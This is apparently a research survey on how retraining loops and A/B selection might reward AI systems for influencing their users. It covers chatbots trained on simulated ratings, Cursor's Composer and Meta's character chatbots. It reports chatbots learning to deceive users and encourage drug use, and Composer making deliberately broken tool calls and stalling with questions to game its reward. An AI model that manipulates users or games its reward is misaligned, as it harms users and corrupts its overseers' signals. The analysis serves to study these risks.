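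Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, both with and without population-based training, using the same random seeds for both. Every ten steps, the outer loop copied the parameters of the most accurate recommenders over those of the least accurate, without changing their training settings. All the recommenders in a trial started with identical audiences, which then developed separately.

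With the outer loop, the recommenders learned faster and predicted clicks more accurately. Their mix of users also became uniform sooner, and the users' interests moved further from where they had started. These patterns held across a range of settings, as long as the user types began with roughly equal shares and the mix of users could change faster than their interests.

The faster change could come from faster learning rather than from the outer loop selecting for influence. A recommender that learns faster shows people articles they like sooner, which makes them more loyal even if nothing rewards that effect. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Those with the outer loop had changed their audiences less than those without it when accuracy was below 60%, but more when it was above 60%. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong learners pick up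 the incentive, which would be worrying because real recommenders are much stronger than these.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison does not fully separate good prediction from influence. Accuracy depends partly on how uniform the audience has become, so two recommenders with equal accuracy may have reached it in different ways and at different times. In the unit tests, a learner had to accept an immediate loss to improve its future data, which made it easy to tell when the outer loop had changed its behaviour. Influence in the news service may not require such a loss, because showing people what they like may be both the best immediate choice and the one that changes them most. The simulation is better evidence that an outer loop can speed up a shift in the audience than that the recommenders gave up accuracy to cause it.

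Context swapping had no significant effect here on how fast or how far audiences changed under population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment, because once the audiences have diverged, a recommender that fits one may be wrong for the next. A company that moved a recommender between countries every day would have the same problem. The method works best when the environments stay similar, but a recommender's influence on its users makes the environments differ.

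### From copied learners to product releases

The essay *Non-myopia stories* extends the argument about outer loops to engineers who adjust a training setup and keep what works. A company does something similar when it tests several versions of a product, keeps the best and trains the next candidates from it.

The most obvious difference is the number of candidates, since the unit tests often needed large populations before cooperation spread and a company may test only a few versions at a time. But the learners in the game were compared on the result of a single step, which is mostly luck. Suppose one agent cooperates 60% of the time and another 40%. On a single step, the more cooperative agent scores higher 44% of the time and lower 33% of the time, and otherwise they tie. If each agent instead played 10,000 separate copies of the game, their average rewards would be about −0.2 and −0.3,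 with a standard error of less than 0.01 on the difference. The more cooperative agent would then win practically every time. A company with millions of users can therefore select reliably for a small influence even if it compares only two versions.

Even with a large sample, a test can select for influence on users only if some versions influence them more than others, for example by making them more dependent. In the game, this variation came from random starting parameters and chance during training. In a company, it comes from the changes developers try and the side effects of those changes. Developers choose these changes deliberately, which could make influence more or less common than it would be by chance. They may also recognize a manipulative version and reject it despite its score, whereas population-based training selects only on the score.

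Selection also has to be repeated to build up a strong habit. Choosing once between two versions that differ slightly in how often they decide for the user increases dependence only slightly. If the company trains new candidates from the winner and chooses again, the increases can add up, as long as training in between doesn't undo them. In the unit tests, this depended on the interval. For a company, it would depend on how much each round of myopic training changes the habit and how often the company chooses a version based on deployment results.

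The outer loop also ignores effects that appear after its own interval. Jaderberg and colleagues call population-based training greedy because it copies whatever is ahead at the moment of scoring. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes how this can leave networks worse than those trained on a good hand-made schedule, which often holds the learning rate high for a long time before lowering it. By the same reasoning, a company that compares versions over thirty days might select for influence that raises ratings within a month, but it would reject a version whose ratings fell for two months before any benefit appeared.

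In another simplification, each learner in the experiments had its own copy of the environment and collected all the benefits of changing it, except under context swapping. In an A/B test, people in different groups talk to each other, and they may also use a rival company's assistant, which then serves users whom another model has changed. Both make it less certain that the version that influenced users gets the credit for it.

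*ai mistake seeding* suggests how a similar incentive might look in a chatbot. Suppose raters prefer an answer that corrects an earlier mistake to an answer that was right from the start. A chatbot could then score well by making mistakes and correcting them later. Training that rewards only the last response would teach it to correct mistakes but not to plant them, because the reward for the correction doesn't reach the earlier answer. An outer loop that compared models over whole conversations could favour the model that plants mistakes. This example is hypothetical, but it has the same structure as the game, with a small loss now and a larger gain later. Researchers could test for it, for example, by checking whether models make more mistakes early in a conversation when the outer loop scores whole conversations than when it scores single answers.

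Users can do some of the selecting by choosing which outputs to share. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025), researchers repeatedly released language models and trained each new generation on a curated selection of earlier outputs, which made the models considerably better at planning. They argue that this works much like reinforcement learning, except that nobody writes down the reward. They also note that GPT-3.5 was trained on web data from after GPT-3's release, including texts that people had made with GPT-3 and chosen to share.

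This process selects outputs and not whole models, so it doesn't automatically reward a model for having changed its users. Whether the reward includes such changes depends largely on when people choose what to share. The implicit reward is immediate if they share an answer because it looks good on first reading. But if they share a plan only after following it and seeing the results, the reward includes the plan's later effects, among them any effects on the people who judge it. Farquhar and colleagues' defence excludes these later effects by requiring the overseer to judge each action in advance, but people who post texts on the web follow no such rule.

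## Chatbots retrained on simulated users

The learners in those experiments could influence their data only in the one or two ways the researchers had built in. A chatbot has more ways to influence its users, since it can flatter, lie, leave things out and adapt to the person it is talking to. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what chatbots learn from repeated rounds of training on user ratings. Language models played the users, because collecting ratings from real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful.

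### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already gone through safety training. It had four tasks:

- Therapy: a user describes a problem such as gambling or drug use and wants approval for it. The chatbot replies once.
- Booking: a user wants a flight, hotel or ticket, but the booking tool always fails, and the user can't see this. The conversation has two turns.
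- Advice: a user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and may then do it. This also takes two turns.
- Politics: a user asks a question that reveals their political views. The chatbot replies once.

Each round of training worked as follows:

1. The current chatbot held new conversations, starting from situations that another language model had written in advance.
2. A language model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10.
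3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. Out of 160 conversations, that makes ten of each.
4. Training made replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second group less likely. The resulting chatbot started the next round.

For the last step, the researchers used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from single replies labelled good or bad, so it doesn't need two replies to the same message. In the therapy and politics tasks, the training was fully myopic because each conversation had only one reply. In the other two tasks, the chatbot's first reply could also get credit for a better rating later in the same conversation.

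At first, the chatbot behaved well almost everywhere except in some advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, the trained chatbot praised a pharmacist's plan to sell medication from work to pay for lottery tickets. In the booking task, it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded or tried to talk users out of their trips. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

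In these first experiments, every user rewarded harmful replies, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed in users who gave better ratings to good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the chatbot learned to recognize them from notes about their character and encouraged their harmful plans, while treating everyone else appropriately. It learned to target these users even faster when the only difference in the notes was that they liked red and the others liked blue.

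In another test, the two groups had identical notes and opening messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others. A blog post by the researchers, also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, suggests that the number of susceptible users matters more than their share. At a company with ten million users, 0.1% would be 10,000 people.

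### Remedies that missed the manipulation

Williams and colleagues first tried adding standard safety examples to every training round, but this helped little, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. The examples improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, although the therapy chatbot remained harmful. These tests were also poor at detecting the problem. When 2% of therapy users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original.

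The researchers also had a second language model filter out harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm but didn't reliably prevent it. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter often missed. In the therapy task, the filter recognized most harmful replies, yet the chatbot still learned to produce them. According to the blog post, the chatbot seems to have extrapolated from conversations that passed the filter, where slightly worse advice got slightly better ratings. Eventually the filter rejected almost all of the chatbot's therapy conversations.

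### New users in every round

These experiments retrain the chatbot repeatedly, but no starting situation appears twice in a run, so a user whom the chatbot persuades in the third round never returns in the fourth. A language model wrote the notes about each user before training began, so they aren't a memory of earlier conversations, although they resemble one. The language model that rates the replies doesn't change either, so only the chatbot's parameters carry changes from one round to the next.

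Williams and colleagues call the behaviour *feedback gaming*. They think *feedback tampering* fits better when an AI system changes people in deeper and more lasting ways, for example by altering their preferences or values.

The study includes a simple form of selection between versions. For many of the results, the researchers evaluated the version with the highest reward, as they expect a developer would. But every version met new users, so an earlier version's influence on users couldn't raise its score. The experiments show that repeated retraining can amplify manipulation that increases reward within a conversation, but they don't test whether it also favors influence that increases reward only after the next release.

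They also provide little evidence about slower influence within a conversation. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable, and the chatbots were not much more harmful than with one or two steps. The researchers attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

In one example, a trained chatbot wrote out its reasoning before encouraging a user to take methamphetamine. One reason it gave was that it had to "keep him coming back to therapy". No user ever came back during training. The researchers had also instructed the chatbot to keep asking itself why it wanted each goal, which encourages it to invent motives. A stated wish to keep users is therefore weak evidence that training rewarded keeping them.

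A more recent experiment shows that harmful behaviour can grow over repeated training even when nobody rewards it. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, started with a model that refused or safely answered 20 harmful requests. A simulated user praised its refusals. Training then taught the model to write, without seeing any feedback, what it would have written if it had seen the feedback. After many repetitions, the model complied with up to 64% of the harmful requests in a separate test, compared with 31% at the start. In another version, replacing the simulated user with the single word "Excellent" raised the compliance rate to 97%.

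These figures come from the point in training where the model was most harmful, so they overstate what a provider would typically see. But they mean that we can't infer an incentive just because harm rises round after round in a simulation.

### Preferences that carry over

In the model that Wei and colleagues analyse, users do carry changes from one round to the next. Let p_t(x) be the share of outputs of kind x that the model produces in round t, and let w_t be a list of numbers describing what users currently like. A user's chance of picking an output from those on offer is proportional to exp(τ × r), where r measures how well the output matches w_t, and τ sets how strongly users favour better matches. The next model learns from these picks, possibly mixed with a fixed set of outside data:

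p_{t+1}(x) = (1 − η) p_ref(x) + η p_t(x) H_t(x)

Here η is the fraction of training data that comes from users' picks, p_ref describes the outside data, and H_t(x) measures how much more often users pick x than the model offers it. Users' preferences then move towards the new model's average output, φ̄(p_{t+1}), at a speed β:

w_{t+1} = (1 − β) w_t + β φ̄(p_{t+1})

Suppose the advice assistant makes the decision in 60% of its outputs and explains in the other 40%, and users start out liking both equally. With τ = 5, β = 0.1, no outside data, and users picking from a very large number of outputs, the share of decisions in the first seven rounds is 60%, 62%, 67%, 75%, 84%, 93% and 98%. If we reset users to indifference before every round, the share stays at 60%. The difference comes entirely from the change in users, even though each round only fits their latest picks.

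The comparison with reset users matters because decisions can become similarly dominant even when users' preferences never change. For example, if users always prefer decisions by 0.1 in r, an assistant that starts out giving decisions 50% of the time will give them more than 95% of the time after six rounds.

Wei and colleagues' main image experiment has this problem. They repeatedly retrained an image generator on those of its own images that simulated users picked. The images came from ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and ships. When the simulated users initially preferred only airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. But fixed preferences would also have favoured airplanes or cats throughout. Wei and colleagues report that changing β had little effect on the pattern, so the experiment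 confirms that the preferred class comes to dominate but doesn't show that changes in the users caused this.

With enough outside data, the model and its users settle at a single outcome wherever they start. Wei and colleagues prove this under the condition

η(L_p + 2L_w) < 1

where L_p = 2e^{2τ}(2 + e^{2τ}) and L_w = 2τe^{4τ} limit how sharply the next model can respond to changes in the current model and in users' preferences. The condition is extremely strict. At τ = 5, which the experiments used, it allows only about one user-picked example in ten billion. In practice, the outputs stayed close to evenly divided among the ten classes when 10% of the training data came from users' picks. The proof therefore gives little guidance on how much outside data a real product would need.

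Wei and colleagues also show that a provider can choose the outside data to protect particular kinds of output. When picks made up 67% of the training data, their chosen mix kept each of four protected classes above 8% of the images. With an even mix, all four fell below 8%, even though it used fewer picks. However, a single list of preferences represents all of these users, and no real person took part.

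### An assistant that learns every night

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied retraining over many more rounds, with small language models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Each day, a model attempted 30 tasks for simulated users, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. The study includes 127 runs, some lasting a simulated year, and its main question was who should be the judge.

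In most runs, the smaller model shopped in a simulated online store and received a score out of 100 for how well its purchases matched requests. When the judge knew the true outcome, the score rose from 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, the score reached 55 after a week but fell to 27 after two. Telling the model how the user had reacted didn't solve the problem. In year-long runs of this kind, the score peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5, while a model that learned from true outcomes ended at 61.

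Most of this improvement came from learning to finish a purchase. At first, the model bought something in 19% of its test tasks. After two weeks of learning from true outcomes, it did so in 99%, but the products it bought matched the requests no better than before. The results may not carry over to skills that are harder to learn.

Kongsilp also tried a separate judge that read users' reactions and stayed fixed during each run. In three of five runs, one version accepted between one and three failed attempts on the first night because the user had thanked the assistant for trying. Those runs fell to a score of 3 or less the next day and never recovered. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs still scored 53–60 after two weeks, but they had declined to 9–22 by day 60. By then they were learning from only about two attempts a day, few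 of which were failures. Kongsilp doesn't know why the runs declined.

Users' reactions helped even less when users couldn't check the result. In a customer-service task, simulated customers often thanked the assistant after it had changed the wrong thing in a database they couldn't see. The judge classified the thanks correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4%. It still fell to 13% when it was trained only on true successes, most of which came from one type of task.

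Across 97 two-week shopping runs, final scores tended to be lower when a larger share of the accepted attempts were failures (rank correlation −0.81). Part of this correlation is circular, as Kongsilp points out, because a model that has stopped working produces only failures to learn from. The comparison between judges is also partly confounded, because under every judge except the one with true outcomes, the model got a second try at failed shopping tasks, which produced extra training data.

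These runs train many generations of a model, but the model has no lasting influence on users. The simulated shoppers react to each outcome according to fixed rules, whatever the assistant did the week before. The separate judge also stays fixed, so the assistant can't affect how it will be judged. A model that judges itself can affect this, since each night's training may change how it judges the next day's work. But Kongsilp didn't choose between versions, so nothing in the experiment would favour a model for becoming a more lenient judge.

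### What a test across versions would need

To test whether one chatbot version influences feedback on later ones, a simulation needs users who keep their habits and preferences from one version to the next. A fixed language model can play such a user if its input includes the user's history with every earlier version. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a simulator that predicted users' reactions more accurately as the history grew from 10 interactions to 150.

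The researchers would also have to decide how much each conversation changes a user and how quickly the change fades. Experiments with people can inform these choices. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes studies in the United States, the United Kingdom and India that measured changes in beliefs and behaviour. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the view a chatbot was promoting, but only 3.3 points when an interface pointed out the chatbot's manipulative tactics. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that effects were still present after a week and that people recovered less after repeated exposure.

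The simulation then needs a control group whose users go back to their original state before each new version. It also matters who inherits the users that a version has changed. In the original advice assistant example, a decision adds a point to the user's rating the next day. Suppose one line of versions always explains, another always decides, and the provider compares them on the first day of each release. In the first round, explaining wins, 7.0 to 6.8. The ratings on the first day of the second round depend on what happened to the users in between:

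| Users at the start of the second round | Explaining | Deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Stay with the same line of versions | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Go back to their original state | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Keep their habits, but the provider shuffles them between lines | 7.5 | 7.3 |

Deciding wins only if users keep their habits and stay with the same line of models. Shuffling users between lines removes its advantage, just as context swapping removed the advantage of cooperation in the unit tests. A simulation that gave users a memory but divided them at random for each new test would therefore miss this incentive.

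The simulation also has to run for several generations to detect the incentive, and each line must survive long enough for its influence on users to affect its score. If the provider dropped the losing line after the first round, it would never see that deciding wins in later rounds.

Even then, a difference between users who keep their habits and users who are reset wouldn't prove that selection had favored influence, because plain retraining can produce such a difference with the users in Wei and colleagues' model. Researchers should therefore run both conditions twice, once using ratings to choose which lines to continue and once continuing every line. If the cycle selects for influence, choosing between lines should increase dependence more when users keep their habits than when they are reset. Each line should also train only on its own users' ratings, since a combined log could make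 deciding look better even without selection.

The researchers could separate changes in the assistant from changes in its users by testing the final version on new users and giving the first version to users who have been through every round. A company that retrains on live feedback can't make its users forget earlier versions. It could use new customers as a rough control group, although they may differ from long-standing users in other ways.

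## Cursor's coding assistant: a new version every five hours

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI models and retrains one of them, Composer, on real users' interactions several times a day. Composer is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code to carry out a task the programmer describes. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor described the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. SpaceX bought the company that August, and the product became Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

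### One cycle

Each cycle has five steps:

1. Cursor releases a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions with it.
2. Its software converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. Cursor tests the result for serious regressions, partly on CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' work.
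5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new checkpoint.

Each retraining cycle takes about five hours. Cursor trains on data from real users because it can't simulate a programmer well, though it can simulate the programmer's computer well. Because the cycle is short, nearly all the data come from the version being trained. Jackson and colleagues expect that data from earlier versions would make training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

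In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the number of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These are Cursor's own figures, which it published without the length of the test, the number of users or a margin of error.

Cursor had already used the method on Tab, a smaller model that suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. In their simplified example, the reward is 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. A suggestion then has a positive expected reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many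 suggestions as before and rejected fewer.

### Broken tool calls and clarifying questions

Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which must follow a set format. Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid call. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward.

Suppose completing a task scores 1, failing scores −1, and a discarded example counts as 0 because it doesn't affect the update. On an easy task that Composer completes 90% of the time, trying scores 0.8 on average, so trying is better than a broken call. On a hard task that Composer completes 20% of the time, trying scores −0.6 on average, so a broken call is better. Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but training could produce them without Composer planning them, by making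 failed attempts less likely but not broken calls.

Discarding these examples can also make the log misleading. With 50 easy and 50 hard tasks, a model that tries them all completes 55. If it breaks its tool call on every hard task, it completes only 45, but the success rate in the log is 90% because only the easy tasks are recorded. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, trying a hard task is better than breaking the call.

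In the other hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from its edits, and it couldn't receive a penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but Jackson and colleagues say that because of a quirk in the reward function, "the incentive never reverses". They don't explain the quirk. One rule with this effect would deduct a point for each edit the user undoes and give nothing for an edit the user keeps. Even an edit with a 95% chance of being kept would then average −0.05, compared with 0 for a question. Tab's simplified reward avoids this, because a good enough suggestion earns more than no suggestion.

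Without a correction, Composer would have made far fewer edits. Cursor caught the change through monitoring and modified the reward function to stabilize the editing rate, though Jackson and colleagues don't say how.

Developers can run into the same problem in simulated training, without real users. They have to decide what to do with attempts that exceed the maximum length. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) cites earlier work in which discarding such attempts made outputs grow too quickly. In small tests, Cursor saw no benefit from discarding them, so it kept them. In the training project described in *Maco-RL* (2026), reward collapsed repeatedly, partly because the grader penalized invalid tool use too little. After repairs that included ending an attempt with zero reward at its first malformed call, training remained stable for the 100 steps reported.

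Both of Composer's hacks changed which feedback Cursor recorded without requiring any change in the users. Both worked within a single cycle, since a broken tool call or a question avoided a penalty on the current task. In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, they are single-step hacks, which myopic training doesn't prevent. The habits could grow over many cycles because each checkpoint started from the previous one's parameters. But no checkpoint needed to benefit from what an earlier one had done to its users, so the hacks are not evidence of an incentive that spans versions.

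### If users check less

To affect feedback on later versions, a checkpoint's influence would have to outlast it, for example by changing programmers' habits. Suppose Composer ends every task with a confident summary, and over four weeks users come to trust the summaries and stop reading the code. They then keep more edits and complain less, whichever checkpoint they are using. With a release every five hours, they could go through 134 checkpoints in those four weeks, so most of the better feedback would go to checkpoints released after the ones that built the habit.

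The parameter update can only compare the current checkpoint's responses with each other, so it cannot credit earlier checkpoints. In that comparison, users who get a plain summary are just as trusting as those who get a confident one. For the same reason, Krueger and colleagues' REINFORCE agents almost always defected when there was no outer loop. Tab uses a method from the same family as REINFORCE, and Composer's live training may too. Training on one checkpoint's data at a time also avoids the error caused by mixing several versions in one log.

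However, the comparison is noisier than in a simulation. Dmytro Dzhulgakov, whose company Fireworks helped train Composer 2, said in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a simulation can run 16 or 128 attempts at the same task, while a real user's request produces only one.

Even if training doesn't credit any model for changing users, it will adapt to the change. Suppose users become less careful and accept a doubtful Tab suggestion 30% of the time instead of 20%. Under the simplified reward, the expected value of showing it rises from −0.05 to 0.05, so the next versions learn to show it. Similarly, Composer would stop learning to avoid careless edits if users stopped undoing them. As with the biased coin, this is ordinary retraining on changed data, but here it could make the product worse.

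Longer cycles could change this. Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for several hours before users respond. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said in the same interview that Cursor will eventually have to lengthen the time between versions. If a single reward covered a long session, training could reinforce an early response because it made the user less careful later.

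The evaluations before release are harder for a model to influence through users. *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (Jain, 2026) explains that Cursor builds its benchmark by tracing finished code back to the request that produced it, and uses that code as the reference solution. No current user takes part in the test, so users' trust in a checkpoint can't raise its score. But Cursor refreshes the tasks every few months. If its own engineers had also become less careful, their mistakes could enter the reference solutions and favour later models that made the same ones.

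A version is most likely to be rewarded for changing its users in an A/B test. If people use the same version for long enough, growing trust can lead them to keep more of its edits and complain less. Both measures improved in the test of Composer 1.5, though better code would have had the same effect. A single five-hour checkpoint probably wouldn't be in use long enough to benefit from growing trust, but a series of checkpoints trained with the same reward function could. Users have more time to form habits in a week-long comparison, like the engagement tests Meta used to choose between versions of its character chatbots.

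Cursor also runs A/B tests on its *harness*, the software that gives a model its context and tools. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe measuring quality by how much of the agent's code remains after fixed periods and by a language model's judgement of whether the user's replies show satisfaction. They consider a user moving on to the next feature a strong sign of success, but a user who has stopped checking the agent's work will move on too. A harness can stay in use through many checkpoints, so any habits it creates in users have more time to raise its scores. Heule and Katz don't report that this has happened.

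Cursor is also exploring models for particular organizations. Each organization's programmers would then keep using one line of models. The advice assistant's users also had to stay with one line before deciding for them could beat explaining.

A change in the mix of users can affect feedback even if nobody's habits change. Cassano said that people don't use a bad model and therefore give it no feedback. If careful programmers left and trusting ones stayed, later checkpoints would get better ratings. The version that drove the careful programmers away could then score higher in an A/B test that counted only active users.

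### Which faults users catch

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also "harder for the model to get away with". In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users object because they have work to do. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, increasing it improves the model by definition, but reward hacking happens because the reward doesn't capture this.

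Their argument works when users notice a fault and the training system records their reaction. Heule and Katz say that a pasted error report is a reliable sign that the agent failed. Jain notes that live tests catch output that an automatic grader approves but developers find worse to use. In Cursor's two cases, however, user feedback did not correct the problem by itself. Users could see that a broken tool call had left their task unfinished, but Cursor discarded those examples. Cursor noticed the surplus of questions because it was monitoring the editing rate, and the reward kept favouring such questions until Cursor changed it.

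GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a related problem with its coding assistant, Copilot. GitHub originally trained it for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. The acceptance rate alone could look good despite this problem, but developers helped expose it by telling GitHub directly that the measure didn't reflect their needs. GitHub began optimizing for other measures as well, including how much accepted text stayed in the code.

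Real users offer much less protection when a fault changes what they notice. Suppose 10 of every 100 edits contain a hidden fault, and a programmer who reviews an edit catches 80% of such faults. If programmers review everything, they undo 8 edits and keep 92, of which 2 are faulty. If they come to trust Composer and review only a quarter of its edits, chosen at random, they undo 2 and keep 98, of which 8 are faulty. The number of edits kept rises by 6.5%, although Composer writes the same code. In a simpler version of this problem, Kongsilp's simulated customers thanked an assistant for changes to a database they couldn't see.

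The way software records feedback can also favour less careful users. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an outside project that built a training cycle similar to Tab's. The project's system records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who takes longer than that to check a suggestion therefore counts as rejecting it, while one who accepts it without reading gives it a positive reward.

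Cursor could test for these effects by having independent reviewers inspect a random sample of the edits users kept. It could also give the same checkpoint to new and long-time users and compare how many planted faults each group finds in a controlled exercise. Tracking code survival over a longer period would help only if someone eventually discovered the faults, and by then Cursor would have replaced the checkpoint many times.

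Later reports don't settle whether users catch reward hacking. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes Cursor as saying that it found further reward hacks with monitoring tools, but these arose in synthetic tasks, which involved no users. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports independent tests by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, in which Composer 2.5 took an average of 6.7 minutes per task, compared with 8.8 for a rival system. These tests measure the model's performance, not whether its users have become less careful.

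Users' habits may also affect models outside the five-hour cycle. Cursor says it trained a later model, Grok 4.5, jointly with SpaceXAI on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including interactions between developers and agents. If those data combine feedback on several earlier models without recording each user's history, they could distort training, as any mixed log can.

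## Meta's character chatbots: fifteen versions chosen for engagement

A Cursor checkpoint is in use for only about five hours, so it has little time to benefit from its own influence on users. Meta replaces its character chatbots much less often. These chatbots play invented characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and users can create their own. In March 2026, Meta published an account of how it developed them, a process it calls CharacterFlywheel. Between January 2024 and April 2025, it built fifteen versions, V1 to V15. The last eight came after the public launch in July 2024, about three to six weeks apart. Meta tested each of them on live users for a week and judged it mainly by how much people used it.

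### How Meta trains a version

Training starts from Llama 3.1, Meta's general-purpose language model, in the size with 70 billion parameters. It has three stages:

1. The model learns to imitate good replies. Meta gets many of these by generating several replies to the same message and keeping the best one, if a reward model scores it highly enough. The messages come from internal testers and from real users' conversations with deployed versions.
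2. A short round of training on pairs of better and worse replies fixes urgent problems with safety and style.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to the latest message in existing conversations, and training makes highly scored replies more likely.

Meta trains its main reward models on comparisons by human annotators, who judge replies largely by how engaging they are. It has to keep updating these models because a reward model matched the annotators' choices only 50–55% of the time, hardly better than chance, on live test conversations collected later. The match improved after training on the new data, and the latest model reached 65% across all such data. The annotators made these judgements, not the users whom earlier versions could have influenced, so the results are not good evidence that users were changing.

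Meta also trained models to predict two signals from users: whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes, and whether they would give a thumbs up. In a small study, these models mostly agreed with the annotators' reward model about which versions were better. But Meta found four problems with using them as rewards:

- Users often give no thumbs up to a clarifying question but do give one to the answer that follows. Training on thumbs up therefore discourages questions, the opposite of what happened with Composer.
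- Thumbs up often come at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so the flattery gets credit. OpenAI had a related problem with thumbs-up data.
- Some uses, such as romantic role-play, have a different rate of positive feedback from others, such as image generation. A model can predict feedback by recognizing the use, without judging the reply.
- The predictions depended too much on how satisfied the user already seemed in earlier turns.

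The last problem resembles the advice assistant's mixed log, but occurs within a single conversation. If earlier replies put the user in a good mood, the current reply gets credit for it. Meta therefore uses these signals only to help rank the candidate replies in the first stage, not as rewards in reinforcement learning.

### How Meta chooses a version

Before release, a version goes through standard benchmarks, comparisons with its predecessor, automatic style checks and a safety review. Meta then runs an A/B test. It typically gives the new version to a random 10% of traffic and the current one to another 10%, and compares two measures over seven days.

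*Breadth* is the average share of days on which a user engages with the chatbots. *Depth* is the average amount of engagement, such as the number of messages sent, among users who engage at all. The table shows how much each version changed them, in percent, with approximate 95% margins:

| Version | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4 ± 1.3 | +3.5 ± 4.4 |
| V9 | +1.7 ± 1.0 | +1.4 ± 4.5 |
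| V10 | +2.1 ± 1.2 | +3.8 ± 3.5 |
| V11 | +4.5 ± 1.0 | +18.2 ± 2.5 |
| V12 | +0.05 ± 0.4 | −2.9 ± 2.7 |
| V13 | +2.1 ± 0.6 | +19.4 ± 2.3 |
| V14 | +8.8 ± 2.4 | +11.2 ± 3.9 |
| V15 | +0.4 ± 0.5 | +5.0 ± 1.0 |

Meta reports that seven of the eight versions improved engagement. All but V8 increased breadth and all but V12 increased depth, but on each measure only five of the gains are larger than their margins of error. Multiplying the changes together gives a total rise of about 21% in breadth and 74% in depth over the eight versions. These totals are probably too high, because people may lose interest in a change they enjoyed in its first week.

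Meta treats V12 as the failure. On messages from real users, its reward model scored V12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, the highest rate for any version. On messages from internal testers, the rate was only 43.7%. Meta concludes that V12 had been trained to score well with the reward model instead of satisfying users, and now aims to keep the rate on user messages below 65%. It says that V13 to V15 stayed within this limit, but it reports a rate of 68.1% for V14, the version with the largest gain in breadth. The gap between the user and tester rates may be a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for V12 and at most 11 for later versions.

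The A/B test was useful here because it exposed a fault that the reward model had not detected. Afterwards the developers changed the annotators' guidelines and the mix of training data, so the week's results affected which individual replies later training would reward. Farquhar and colleagues try to prevent this in their version of myopic training by never letting observed outcomes affect the overseer's judgement.

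### Training scores a reply and the test scores a week

The reinforcement learning stage is strictly myopic. Meta holds the earlier conversation fixed, scores only the next reply, and ignores how the user responds. The A/B test measures what users do over seven days, so if a version affects people on Monday in a way that brings them back on Thursday, the extra visit counts in the test but not in the reward model's score.

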